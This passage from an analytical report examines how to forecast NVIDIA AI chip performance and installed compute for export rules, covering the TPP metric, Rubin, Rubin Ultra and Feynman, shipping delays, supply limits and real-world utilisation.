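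TSMC's coming A16 process will have at most 1.1 times the density of N2P, a version of its 2-nanometre process, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达Rosa CPU采用台积电A16工艺，搭配背面供电技术* (2026). Its main change is to deliver power from the back of the wafer, which wastes less voltage and leaves more room on the front for signal wiring. NVIDIA would also gain density by moving from Rubin's 3-nanometre process to the 2-nanometre generation. If that gain were 1.2 times, the total would be about 1.3 times, well below the 1.62-fold rise in transistors per die from Blackwell to Rubin.

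### Clock speed and power

According to slides from Imperial College London, processor clock speeds generally stopped rising around 2005. The clock speeds of NVIDIA's AI chips still rose 69% between the A100 and Rubin, but NVIDIA also let the chips use far more power. Rubin can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give 1,100 watts for the B300, so Rubin's maximum power is about 2.1 times as high. Rubin's TPP is 2.5 times the B300's, so TPP per watt rises by only about 20% if Rubin's rated speed assumes full power. The gain in speed per watt at 8 bits is larger, about 86%, because the B300's TPP depends on its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

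Rubin's users can limit its power to less than 2,300 watts. NVIDIA's default setting is 1,800 watts, which the company considers the most efficient. Chu and colleagues estimate that the 2,300-watt setting raises a rack's power use by 20% and its performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI developers already run their chips below maximum power, partly because electricity is scarce. An export rule based on TPP counts speed that such buyers don't use.

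*Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional processors could still perform 50 to 1,000 times more computations per unit of energy before reaching physical limits. The nearer limit is how much heat a cooling system can remove from one package. Doubling the power again would bring a chip to 4,600 watts.

### Matrix units

The first tensor cores, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four blocks of numbers in one step, which takes 64 multiplications. Multiplying two n-by-n blocks requires loading 2n² numbers and performing n³ multiplications. Each multiplication uses two of the loaded numbers, so the chip uses each number n times. Larger blocks therefore need less wiring and control circuitry for each multiplication.

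Patel and colleagues believe NVIDIA went from 32-by-32 arrays in Hopper to 64-by-64 in Blackwell. Google's TPUs use 256-by-256 arrays, so NVIDIA could go further. However, large arrays are harder to program and more vulnerable to manufacturing defects. NVIDIA can disable a small faulty unit and still sell the chip, but a defect in a large array disables much more of the chip.

For Rubin, NVIDIA widened the arrays in one direction. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of K multiplications, which the chip works through in batches. NVIDIA doubled the batch size, so a calculation that takes four rounds on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. NVIDIA could double it again, but the extra multipliers would need transistors. In Rubin, it limited the number of extra transistors by leaving the 16-bit width unchanged. Another doubling would probably require a similar sacrifice elsewhere, and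 NVIDIA has fewer options for this each time.

### Number formats and the B300

Halving the bit length normally leaves TPP unchanged, as with the H100 at 16 and 8 bits. The B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4, so its TPP is 36,000 at both bit lengths.

The B300 is no faster at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it performs 14,000 trillion operations per second, about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed rather than the usual 2 times. Its TPP is therefore 56,000, compared with the 36,000 its 8-bit speed would give.

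NVIDIA achieved this by replacing many of the chip's 64-bit arithmetic units, which mainly serve scientific simulations, with 4-bit and 6-bit ones. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes the new "3xFP4" instructions, which process 96 values along the K direction at a time. The original Blackwell instructions process 64, so the new ones do 1.5 times as much work. This matches the 50% rise in 4-bit speed between the rack-scale versions of the two chips, but the versions sold separately differ by 56%.

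Suppose a rule lets a country import a total TPP of one billion. The country could buy about 27,800 B200s or 17,900 B300s. If its developers train models at 8 bits, the two chips are equally fast, so buying B300s would give them 36% less computing power than buying B200s. Developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic would get about the same total computing power from either purchase.

Rubin returns to the usual ratio, with a 4-bit speed twice its 8-bit speed. As a result, TPP rises 2.5-fold from the B300 to Rubin, while 8-bit speed rises 3.9-fold. From the B200 to Rubin, both rise 3.9-fold. Progress measured by TPP looks fast in 2025 and slower in 2026 because of the B300. A forecaster who uses TPP to measure growth in 8-bit work will get the wrong rate if the series starts or ends with the B300.

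Shorter number formats will eventually stop helping. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, a 3-bit number eight and a 2-bit number four. Representing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) accurately gets harder with so few values.

Rubin has a new mode that stores weights in about 3 bits but multiplies them at 8 bits. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit index into a table of eight 8-bit values, which a block of 512 weights shares. The table adds 64 bits per block, so storage comes to 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits per weight. The chip looks up the 8-bit value before multiplying. This saves memory but does not raise the chip's rated speed. Developers may therefore keep reducing the bits they use to store numbers after the bits used for arithmetic have stopped falling.

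### The 2022 forecast of physical limits

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when these limits would stop progress. Their forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that the number of cores and the size of the transistors explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. They extended the trend in each feature until it reached a limit.

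Their first limit was transistor size, for which they assumed a minimum between roughly 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower end is close to the size of a silicon atom. Their second limit was the number of transistors per core. Once transistors stopped shrinking, designers could still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores could not get any simpler. The median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 and 2033, respectively. They projected that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second on ordinary cores, not tensor cores.

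NVIDIA lists 67 trillion such operations per second for Hopper, 80 trillion for Blackwell and 130 trillion (1.3 × 10¹⁴) for Rubin. Rubin is already within the range where Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected progress to end. They expected the best GPUs to double in speed every 2.69 years until they reached the limit, which would have taken Hopper's 67 trillion in 2022 to about 188 trillion in 2026. Ordinary cores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 4.2 years. Speed per die has not improved, at 67 trillion for Hopper, 40 trillion for Blackwell and 65 trillion for Rubin.

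This slow growth does not mean that the physical limit arrived early, because transistors per die doubled over the same period. NVIDIA used most of the additional transistors for tensor cores and other circuits. TPP, which includes tensor cores, rose almost ninefold. The forecast may still prove right about ordinary cores, but they are no longer what matters most for AI or export limits.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also said that they had not accounted for chips built in several layers. They argued that larger dies would not change their conclusion much, because they expected a tenfold increase in area to raise performance only about threefold. But doubling the number of dies in Blackwell nearly doubled matrix performance. AI work divides easily between many identical units, so it benefits more from extra silicon than their rule of thumb implies.

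Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's warning about shrinking transistors remains useful, but the name of a manufacturing process does not indicate how close the limit is. They themselves described process size as a made-up term that only roughly follows real dimensions, and the transistors in a "3-nanometre" process do not measure 3 nanometres.

### Why a projection may be too low or too high

A projection from past TPP may be too low if NVIDIA again makes its shortest format faster than the next shortest by more than the usual factor of two. If a future chip ran 2-bit arithmetic at three times its 4-bit speed, its TPP would rise by 50% even if its 4-bit and 8-bit speeds stayed the same.

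NVIDIA could also free more silicon by cutting 64-bit arithmetic units. Rubin performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores, about the same as Hopper, although it has more than four times as many transistors. For 64-bit matrix work, NVIDIA now combines several passes over Rubin's low-precision tensor cores, and it claims higher speeds this way than Hopper reached with dedicated circuits. NVIDIA could therefore remove most of the remaining 64-bit units from a later version of Rubin, as it did with the B300. This would probably produce a one-time increase in TPP.

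Specialised chips could add useful computing power that TPP barely reflects. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models quickly, and to hire most of its staff. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that the resulting LP30 chip performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 9,600, or 0.6 H100-equivalents. Its 500 megabytes of very fast on-die memory let it produce a model's answers with little delay when it works alongside GPUs.

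Samsung makes the LP30 with an older process, and the chip needs no high-bandwidth memory, so NVIDIA can produce it without giving up any Rubin chips. A projection based only on GPUs would miss this capacity. The capacity may not grow independently of GPU production for long, however, because NVIDIA is designing the later LP40 together with Feynman and plans to have TSMC make it.

Plans for specialised chips also change quickly. NVIDIA first intended to put Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts, in the same racks as ordinary Rubin chips. By February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected it to appear only in separate racks. NVIDIA was also considering versions with high-bandwidth memory, because the cheaper memory it first chose had lost much of its price advantage.

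Projections can also be too high, most likely because they treat one-time gains as part of a steady trend. If growth continued at the full 74% a year, Rubin's TPP of 140,000 would rise to about 1.3 million by 2030, or 82 H100-equivalents. At 55% a year, the rate without the second die, the 2030 chip would equal about 51 H100s. It would equal about 36 at 42% a year, if clock speed also stopped rising, and only about 19 if transistors per die were the only source of growth. The last case is too pessimistic as a central forecast, because NVIDIA has repeatedly found other improvements, but the range shows how much a projection depends on them.

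Shortages mainly affect how many chips are made. In March 2026 Patel and colleagues reported that limited capacity in TSMC's 3-nanometre process was holding back AI chip production across the industry, and that high-bandwidth memory was also scarce. A forecaster could therefore predict Rubin's speed correctly and still overestimate the compute it adds.

Memory suppliers can also fall short on speed. NVIDIA raised Rubin's memory bandwidth target to 22 terabytes per second, well above the industry standard for this type of memory. Chu and colleagues expected the first chips to reach about 20. That shortfall would slow some workloads without lowering Rubin's TPP.

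### Feynman

Feynman could bring the next large increase in silicon per package. According to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*, Huang confirmed at NVIDIA's conference in March 2026 that the company would stack GPU dies from 2028. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO reveals AI chips and Feynman platform for 2028* also lists custom high-bandwidth memory and a new central processor called Rosa among the announced features. In NVIDIA's published software, Feynman is sm_140, while Rubin is SM107 and Blackwell is SM100. Ibarra and colleagues interpret this numbering as a sign that Feynman is a completely new architecture, whereas they consider Rubin a modest revision of Blackwell.

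It is reasonable to assume that TSMC will make Feynman on its A16 process, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the stacked dies. Jon Peddie Research writes that Huang confirmed A16 at the March conference. Before the conference, TrendForce attributed the same information to a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen 'Feynman' GPUs to be built with TSMC's 1.6 nm A16* says NVIDIA will skip the 2-nanometre process and launch Feynman in the second half of 2028.

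Intel's role is still rumour. TrendForce relayed speculation that Intel might make Feynman's connection die and do some of the packaging, while TSMC would keep the main GPU dies. In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* that Intel was about to win a contract for both packaging and wafers. A second supplier could ease shortages, but it would also add another company whose production might fall behind.

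Stacking does not necessarily double a chip's computing silicon. Ibarra and colleagues compare Feynman's design to AMD's MI300X, in which the computing dies sit on top of dies that hold memory and connections. A similar layout would free space on Feynman's computing dies without adding a second full layer of them. According to heise online, the chip in NVIDIA's roadmap drawing looks much smaller than Rubin. Heat also limits stacking, because it has to pass from a lower die through the one above to reach a cooling plate on top.

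NVIDIA has not published a speed for Feynman, but the four factors give a rough range. If transistors per die rise 1.3-fold and nothing else improves, Feynman's TPP would be about 180,000, or 11 to 12 H100-equivalents. If stacking also doubled the computing silicon and k rose as much as it did with Rubin, TPP would be about 630,000, or 40 H100-equivalents. Two more years of growth at 72% a year would give about 415,000. A forecaster who uses that number assumes that Feynman will bring at least one large improvement besides denser transistors.

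## When new chips arrive and how fast they enter use

A projection needs a date for each chip as well as a speed. NVIDIA announces a chip, ships the first units, and later ships it in volume. It takes longer for the new generation to make up most of a country's installed stock. Forecasters who use different dates can disagree by a factor of two or more about the same chip.

Announcement dates are the easiest to find but the most misleading. NVIDIA announced the A100 about a month before shipping it, but announced Rubin more than two years before shipping. TPP rose 28-fold between the two chips, which is growth of 126% a year if measured between announcements, but only about 70% a year if measured between first volume shipments.

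NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024, sent samples to customers in the quarter to July, and shipped it in volume in the quarter to January 2025. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, the GB200 first appears in late 2024 and dominates spending in early 2025. The total stock of shipped chips changed more slowly. Among the chips NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025, Hopper chips still outnumbered Blackwell packages, but Blackwell already had about two-thirds of the combined 8-bit compute.

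### Promised and actual dates

From 2020 to 2024, NVIDIA released a new generation every two years. In 2024 Huang said the company had moved to a yearly schedule, but new architectures still arrive every two years (Blackwell in 2024, Rubin in 2026, Feynman planned for 2028), with "Ultra" versions in the years between. A forecaster who expected a full generation's gain every year, like the 2.5-fold gain from the H100 to the GB200, would have predicted a 6.4-fold rise in TPP from the GB200 by 2026. The actual rise, with Rubin, was 3.5-fold.

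The promised dates in this table are the ones NVIDIA gave publicly.

| Chip | Promised | Shipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | At once, in May 2020 | June 2020 | On time |
| H100 | Third quarter of 2022 | Late 2022 | Up to a quarter late |
| H200 | Second quarter of 2024 | Mid-2024 | On time |
| B200 | Later in 2024 | Volume in the quarter to January 2025 | On time, but late against a tighter plan from May 2024 |
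| B300 | Second half of 2025 | Mid-2025 | On time |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | On time |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due | Reports of a smaller chip and a late rack |
| Feynman | 2028 | Not yet due | Unknown |

None of the six chips that have shipped was a year late, but six is a small sample and the promised dates are imprecise. "Second half of 2026" covers six months, so a chip can slip by a quarter and still count as on time.

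NVIDIA has kept to its release dates more reliably than to its plans for what it will ship. It left Rubin CPX, the chip for reading long prompts, out of its March 2026 conference, and Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* that the chip might return with Feynman in 2028. If the reports about Rubin Ultra are right, it will be a much larger departure from NVIDIA's announced plans.

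### Blackwell's design flaw

In May 2024 Huang told investors that Blackwell production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July and increase in the quarter ending in October. In August NVIDIA said it had changed one of Blackwell's masks, the patterns used to print a chip's layers, because too few of the manufactured chips worked. It moved the production ramp to the quarter ending in January 2025. Huang later said the design flaw was entirely NVIDIA's fault.

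The ramp therefore came about one quarter later than NVIDIA had planned in May, but Blackwell still met the looser promise from March of "later this year". This probably explains why the hardware site Wccftech wrote that Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra had reached volume production on time despite needing changes to both chips and racks.

Blackwell sales grew quickly once the new mask was in use. They reached $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, or 31% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of the company's data-centre compute revenue, which excludes networking equipment. The flaw delayed the start of this growth, but there is little sign that it made the growth slower.

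### Rubin's first quarter

SGNL Intelligence's *NVIDIA's Rubin Is Late. Here's Who Wins and Who Gets Squeezed* (2026), published in March, was the first report of trouble with Rubin. It attributed a one-quarter delay to a shortage of HBM4, the new high-bandwidth memory that Rubin uses. NVIDIA had reportedly ordered fewer initial wafers from TSMC because it would not have enough memory to go with them. The report is weak evidence because the site is anonymous and relies on unnamed suppliers. It is also hard to check against the outcome, because a one-quarter delay would still have left Rubin within its promised half-year.

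By July, Rubin was in full production, with shipments to eight cloud companies due in the autumn, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. In August NVIDIA forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter to 25 October, and it met that forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* called the forecast ramp the fastest in the company's history.

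Rubin's first-quarter sales were a record in dollars but not as a share of data-centre revenue. Rubin made up about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that NVIDIA reported for the quarter, compared with Blackwell's 31% in its first quarter of volume shipments. Total data-centre revenue had tripled between the two quarters. A forecaster who assumed that Rubin would take over as fast as Blackwell did would have overestimated its first-quarter share by more than half.

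The number of chips is also hard to estimate from revenue because NVIDIA does not publish a price for its Rubin racks. For illustration, if a 72-chip rack sold for $5 million, $20 billion in revenue would mean 4,000 racks with 288,000 packages, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by TPP. At $7 million a rack, it would mean about 206,000 packages, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

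On 30 June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra in favour of a two-die version with about half the performance. The reported reason was manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). In tests of the four-die package, the substrate reportedly bent in several directions, so the dies did not make full contact with it (龙, *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn).

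TSMC is developing an alternative that builds packages on large rectangular panels, which would leave room for more dies. One estimate puts mass production between late 2028 and the first half of 2029. If four-die packages have to wait for this method, they will miss 2027 and may come too late for the first Feynman chips.

Half of Rubin Ultra's planned TPP of 280,000 is 140,000, the same as the ordinary Rubin's. If SemiAnalysis is right, TPP per package might therefore not rise between 2026 and 2027. Rubin Ultra could still be the better chip because of its memory. Half of the original design's 1 terabyte would be about 500 gigabytes, compared with Rubin's 288.

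Wccftech relayed a different account of the change, in which no performance is lost because NVIDIA would put two of the smaller packages on each board. A board would still have four dies and the same amount of memory. The two accounts are compatible, since one describes performance per package and the other performance per board. In both, each package is half as powerful, which is what matters for a quota on the number of packages.

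In the second report, on 6 July, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber, the rack NVIDIA had designed to connect 144 Rubin Ultra packages, had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. The cause was the midplane, a large circuit board that joins the GPU trays at the front of the rack to the switch trays behind them. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the board has 78 layers, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together, with wiring no more than 25 micrometres wide. Connecting 144 GPUs without it would take more than 20,000 cables.

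NVIDIA's fallback was to place two of its current racks back to back and connect them with copper. It dropped the plan because cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of maintaining it, according to SemiAnalysis. A third option, the NVL576, would connect eight current racks with optical links, but SemiAnalysis expected it to be late too or to ship only in small numbers. The meaning of "NVL576" changed between NVIDIA's roadmaps, from a single Kyber rack with 576 dies in the 2025 plan to eight racks with 576 packages in the 2026 plan.

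SemiAnalysis expected NVIDIA to make up for the missing Kyber racks by selling many more of its current Oberon racks. A Kyber rack with four-die packages would have held 576 dies, while an Oberon rack with 72 two-die packages holds 144, so NVIDIA would need to sell four Oberon racks to replace each Kyber rack. A country that bought them would have about the same rated compute but would not have fast connections between all the chips. The Kyber delay therefore has little effect on projections of rated compute, as long as Rubin Ultra itself ships on time in Oberon racks.

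Li (2026) reported in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* that NVIDIA denied a delay and said its roadmap was unchanged. Suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to alter NVIDIA's chip plans, according to Tu (2026) in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. On 15 July Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems and the company said "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang did not address the Kyber reports.

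Huang resigned in November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the first earnings call under her leadership. In the company's results, Kress said that "our roadmap is on track", but she did not mention Rubin Ultra or Kyber in that statement.

These replies do not settle much, because NVIDIA did not say which roadmap it meant. Some of SemiAnalysis's critics complained that a well-known leaker had already posted the four-die cancellation in March. If they were right, a roadmap described as "intact" in July could already have included a two-die Rubin Ultra. The question was still open in early December 2026. The two-die version looks more likely, because the reports are more specific than NVIDIA's denials. The Kyber delay is less certain. A delay of more than 12 months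 would push Kyber to about the second half of 2028, close to Feynman's planned launch, so NVIDIA may build few Kyber racks for Rubin Ultra.

### What a delay costs

If chip performance grows at a steady yearly rate g, a delay of d years leaves the newest chip below its projected speed by

**Shortfall = 1 − (1 + g)^(−d)**

If chip performance grows 62.3% a year, a 12-month delay makes the newest chip on any given date about 38% slower than projected (1 − 1/1.623). Faster growth makes the shortfall from the same delay larger.

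| Delay | At 36% growth a year | At 62.3% | At 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| 6 months | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| 12 months | 26% | 38% | 42% |

Blackwell's one-quarter slip falls in the first row. The formula can also be used in reverse to convert a loss of performance into an equivalent delay. Halving Rubin Ultra's performance has the same effect as delaying it by about 17 months, because performance doubles every 1.43 years at 62.3% growth. No NVIDIA shipment since 2020 has been that late.

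Real chips arrive in steps, so the shortfall on a particular date is rarely 38%. With a new generation every two years, growth of 62.3% a year means each generation is 2.6 times as fast as the last. If one generation is a year late, the newest chip is 62% slower than planned during that year, and the shortfall then disappears until the next launch. If Feynman slipped from late 2028 to late 2029, a projection for mid-2029 would be off by a full generation, but one for the end of 2030 might be unaffected if NVIDIA kept its later chips on schedule.

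A lasting slowdown in chip releases throws projections off more over time than a single delay does. If each generation took two and a half years instead of two and brought the same 2.6-fold gain, yearly growth would fall from 62% to 47%. Assuming smooth growth, the newest chip would be 32% below projection after four years and 54% below after eight. A forecaster who sees one late chip can't yet tell whether it is a single delay or the start of a slower release schedule.

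### The installed stock

Most of the compute a country has in a given year comes from chips it bought in earlier years, which a delay in new chips cannot affect. A simple model adds up the compute from each year's purchases, or cohort, as C = N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + …, and drops a cohort once its owners retire the chips.

The table shows the stock of chips, in millions of H100-equivalents, that a country would have at the end of 2030 if it bought 100,000 of the newest chips each year and used each for five years. The B300 of 2025 equals about 2.3 H100s at 16 bits, and in this example performance grows 62.3% a year from there. When a chip is late, the country buys the same number of the previous year's model.

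| Year of purchase | On schedule | Only the 2030 chip a year late | Every chip from 2028 a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2027 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2028 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2029 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| 2030 | 2.56 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| **Installed stock** | **6.08** | **5.10** | **4.12** |
| Below schedule | | 16% | 32% |

In both delayed cases, the newest chip in 2030 is 38% slower than planned. Delaying that chip alone lowers the stock by only 16%, because 2030 purchases make up 42% of the total. If the whole schedule slips in 2028, the loss grows to 32% by 2030 and would reach 38% once the country had retired all the chips from before the slip.

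The 16% shortfall depends heavily on buyers accepting the older model. If they waited instead, they would buy nothing in 2030 and the stock would be 42% below schedule, a larger shortfall than the newest chip's. Buyers limited by money rather than a quota would do better than the table shows. The price of each year's best chip has risen by about 22.7% a year, so the same budget would buy about 22.7% more of the previous year's model, and the stock would be only about 10% below schedule.

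Growth in the number of chips bought each year has the opposite effect, because it gives recent purchases more weight. If the country bought 40% more chips each year, the 2030 purchases would make up 57% of the stock, and a delay to the 2030 chip would lower the total by 22%. Large American buyers are closer to this case than a country under a fixed quota is.

The age at which owners retire chips has only a modest effect on the loss from a delay. The stock falls by 19% if they retire chips after three years and by 15% if they never retire them. Owners can respond to a delay by keeping old chips longer. In the table's example, using the 2025 chips for one more year would cut the loss from 16% to 12%.

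Owners seem to keep chips for a long time. Hopper chips brought in about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, their thirteenth on sale, according to VectorShift's summary of NVIDIA's earnings call. That was about 4% of the company's data-centre revenue. On the same call, NVIDIA described the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips already in use as fully utilised. The first Ampere chips were then more than five years old. A generation can therefore almost disappear from sales while its chips are still in use, and a projection that treats falling sales as a sign of retirement will remove them too early.

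The same method can estimate the effect of the reported change to Rubin Ultra. Suppose a country buys 100,000 packages a year: H100s in 2024, GB200s in 2025, B300s in 2026, Rubins in 2027 and Rubin Ultras in 2028. Measured by TPP, each package equals 1, 2.5, 3.5, 8.8 and 17.7 H100s, respectively, if Rubin Ultra has four dies. The stock at the end of 2028 would then be 3.35 million H100-equivalents. A two-die Rubin Ultra would be half as fast, but the stock would be only 27% smaller, at 2.46 million. A one-year delay to the four-die version would give the same result, since the country would buy ordinary Rubins in 2028. The two cases would differ only from 2029, when the country could buy the four-die version if it had been delayed but not if it had been cancelled.

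### Supply limits on the ramp

The model assumes that buyers can get as many of the newest chips as they want, which is rarely true in the first year. NVIDIA needs processor wafers, advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory for every chip, and the scarcest of these limits N, the number of packages it can make in a year:

**N = the smallest of W/w, K/k and H/h**

W, K and H are the yearly supplies of wafers, packaging capacity and memory stacks, and w, k and h are the amounts that one package needs. Rubin carries eight memory stacks, and the four-die Rubin Ultra would have carried 16. If memory makers could supply 16 million suitable stacks a year, NVIDIA could build two million Rubins or one million four-die Rubin Ultras, using four million dies either way. When memory is the limit, cancelling the four-die chip therefore hardly changes the total compute NVIDIA can make, but it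 spreads that compute across twice as many packages, which matters a great deal under a quota that counts packages.

The HBM4 shortage that SGNL Intelligence reported fits this pattern, because extra wafers would have been useless without memory. Blackwell uses an earlier type of memory and an older TSMC process, so NVIDIA could keep making it while Rubin was short of parts. The model's assumption about substitution is therefore reasonable for the Rubin ramp. It would be less reasonable if packaging were the limit, because Blackwell and Rubin need the same kind of advanced packaging.

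A slow ramp lowers the compute a country buys in a year even if the new chip arrives on time, and a list of launch dates won't show this loss. If half the chips a country buys in a year are Rubins and half are B300s, the average chip provides about 6.2 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP. If only a fifth are Rubins, the average is about 4.6, or 26% less. At 62.3% growth, a delay of more than seven months would cause the same reduction.

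NVIDIA is spending heavily to secure supply. Its total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Shilov. Kress raised the forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75%. But revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, because rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for that year. If its average price rose by 15%, revenue growth of 75% would mean only 52% more chips.

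## From rated performance to useful work

A chip with twice the TPP rarely does twice the work. TPP measures how fast the arithmetic circuits can run, but those circuits often sit idle while numbers arrive from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches on a real workload:

**Utilisation = operations per second achieved ÷ rated operations per second**

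Suppose a training program reaches 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second on an H200, whose rated speed is 1,979 trillion. Utilisation is then 40%. If the same program reaches 1,350 trillion on a B300, whose rated speed is 4,500 trillion, utilisation falls to 30%. The B300 then does 1.7 times as much work as the H200, although its 8-bit speed is 2.3 times as high and its TPP is 3.5 times as high.

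### When memory sets the limit

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate whether arithmetic or memory holds a workload back:

**Highest possible speed = the smaller of P and B × I**

P is the chip's rated speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the workload's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200 and 8 for the B200. The B300's is also about 8. Memory bandwidth is the limit when I is below P/B, and rated speed is the limit when I is above it. At 8 bits, P/B is about 412 operations per byte for the H200 and 563 for the B300.

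Training involves multiplying very large matrices. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes 2n³ operations, where n is 8,192. At 8 bits per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3n² bytes. The intensity is therefore 2n/3, or about 5,500 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed limits performance on both chips.

Text generation is different because a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a chip serving one user performs two operations per byte. If it serves 64 users together, it can use each weight 64 times per read, which raises the intensity to 128 operations per byte.

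| Workload at 8 bits | Operations per byte | H200 limit, trillion per second | B300 limit, trillion per second | B300 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, 1 user | 2 | 9.6 | 16 | 1.7 times |
| Text generation, 64 users | 128 | 614 | 1,024 | 1.7 times |
| Text generation, 256 users | 512 | 1,979 | 4,096 | 2.1 times |
| Training, large matrices | 5,500 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.3 times |

When serving one user, both chips run at less than 1% of their rated speed. None of these workloads gains as much as TPP does, because the B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit speed.

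Tests of real systems show a similar shortfall. The B300 has the same memory bandwidth as the B200 but much faster 4-bit arithmetic. The cloud company Lambda compared the two on MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests from the industry group MLCommons. With the same software, the rack-scale version of the B300 produced 1.22 to 1.29 times as much text as the B200, although its rated 4-bit speed is about 1.67 times as high. Lambda had to estimate the B200 result by halving that of an eight-chip system. On another model, the rack-scale B300 achieved up to 1.4 times the performance of the rack-scale B200, against a rated 1.5 times, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*.

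The table leaves out each user's context, the text the model has to take into account. Chips store intermediate results for this text in a KV cache and read them again for every new token. Users' contexts mostly differ, so serving more users together does not reduce the amount of cached data read per user. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, build up especially long contexts. In the coding and office tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

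Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of each year's best chips grew 29.6% a year, while 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 68.7%. At those rates, bandwidth would rise 3.7-fold over five years and arithmetic speed 13.7-fold. Bandwidth limits text generation for a few users, so applying the arithmetic rate to that work would overestimate the gain by a factor of 3.7.

Rubin is an exception to this trend. Its planned bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second is 2.75 times the B200's, or growth of 66% a year, compared with 33% for 16-bit speed. Part of this jump comes from the switch to HBM4, whose stacks have connections twice as wide, a change memory makers do not make in every generation. Bandwidth forecasts also matter for export rules because a US rule of January 2026 limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

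### Memory size and links between chips

Useful gains can also be much larger than rated gains, especially for models that barely fit on older chips. A model with one trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for users' contexts. Eight B300s have 2,144 gigabytes of usable memory, which leaves 1,644. Memory per chip is 3.4 times as large, but the space for contexts is almost 12 times as large, so the newer system can serve many more users at once.

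Fast links between chips have a similar effect. Many large models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. If each layer has 256 experts and uses eight per token, each expert handles one token in 32 on average. To keep a B300 fully busy with 8-bit arithmetic, each expert must process about 281 tokens each time its weights are read, which requires about 9,000 active users. Each chip would have to hold the contexts of about 1,125 users if the work were split across eight chips, but only about 125 if it were split across 72.

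This works only if tokens can move quickly to the chips that hold their experts. A B300 in an ordinary server has fast links to seven other chips, while one in an NVL72 rack has fast links to 71. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that each chip in the rack has about 1.9 times the capacity for agent work of one in the server, even though both use Blackwell Ultra silicon. TPP does not include this gain.

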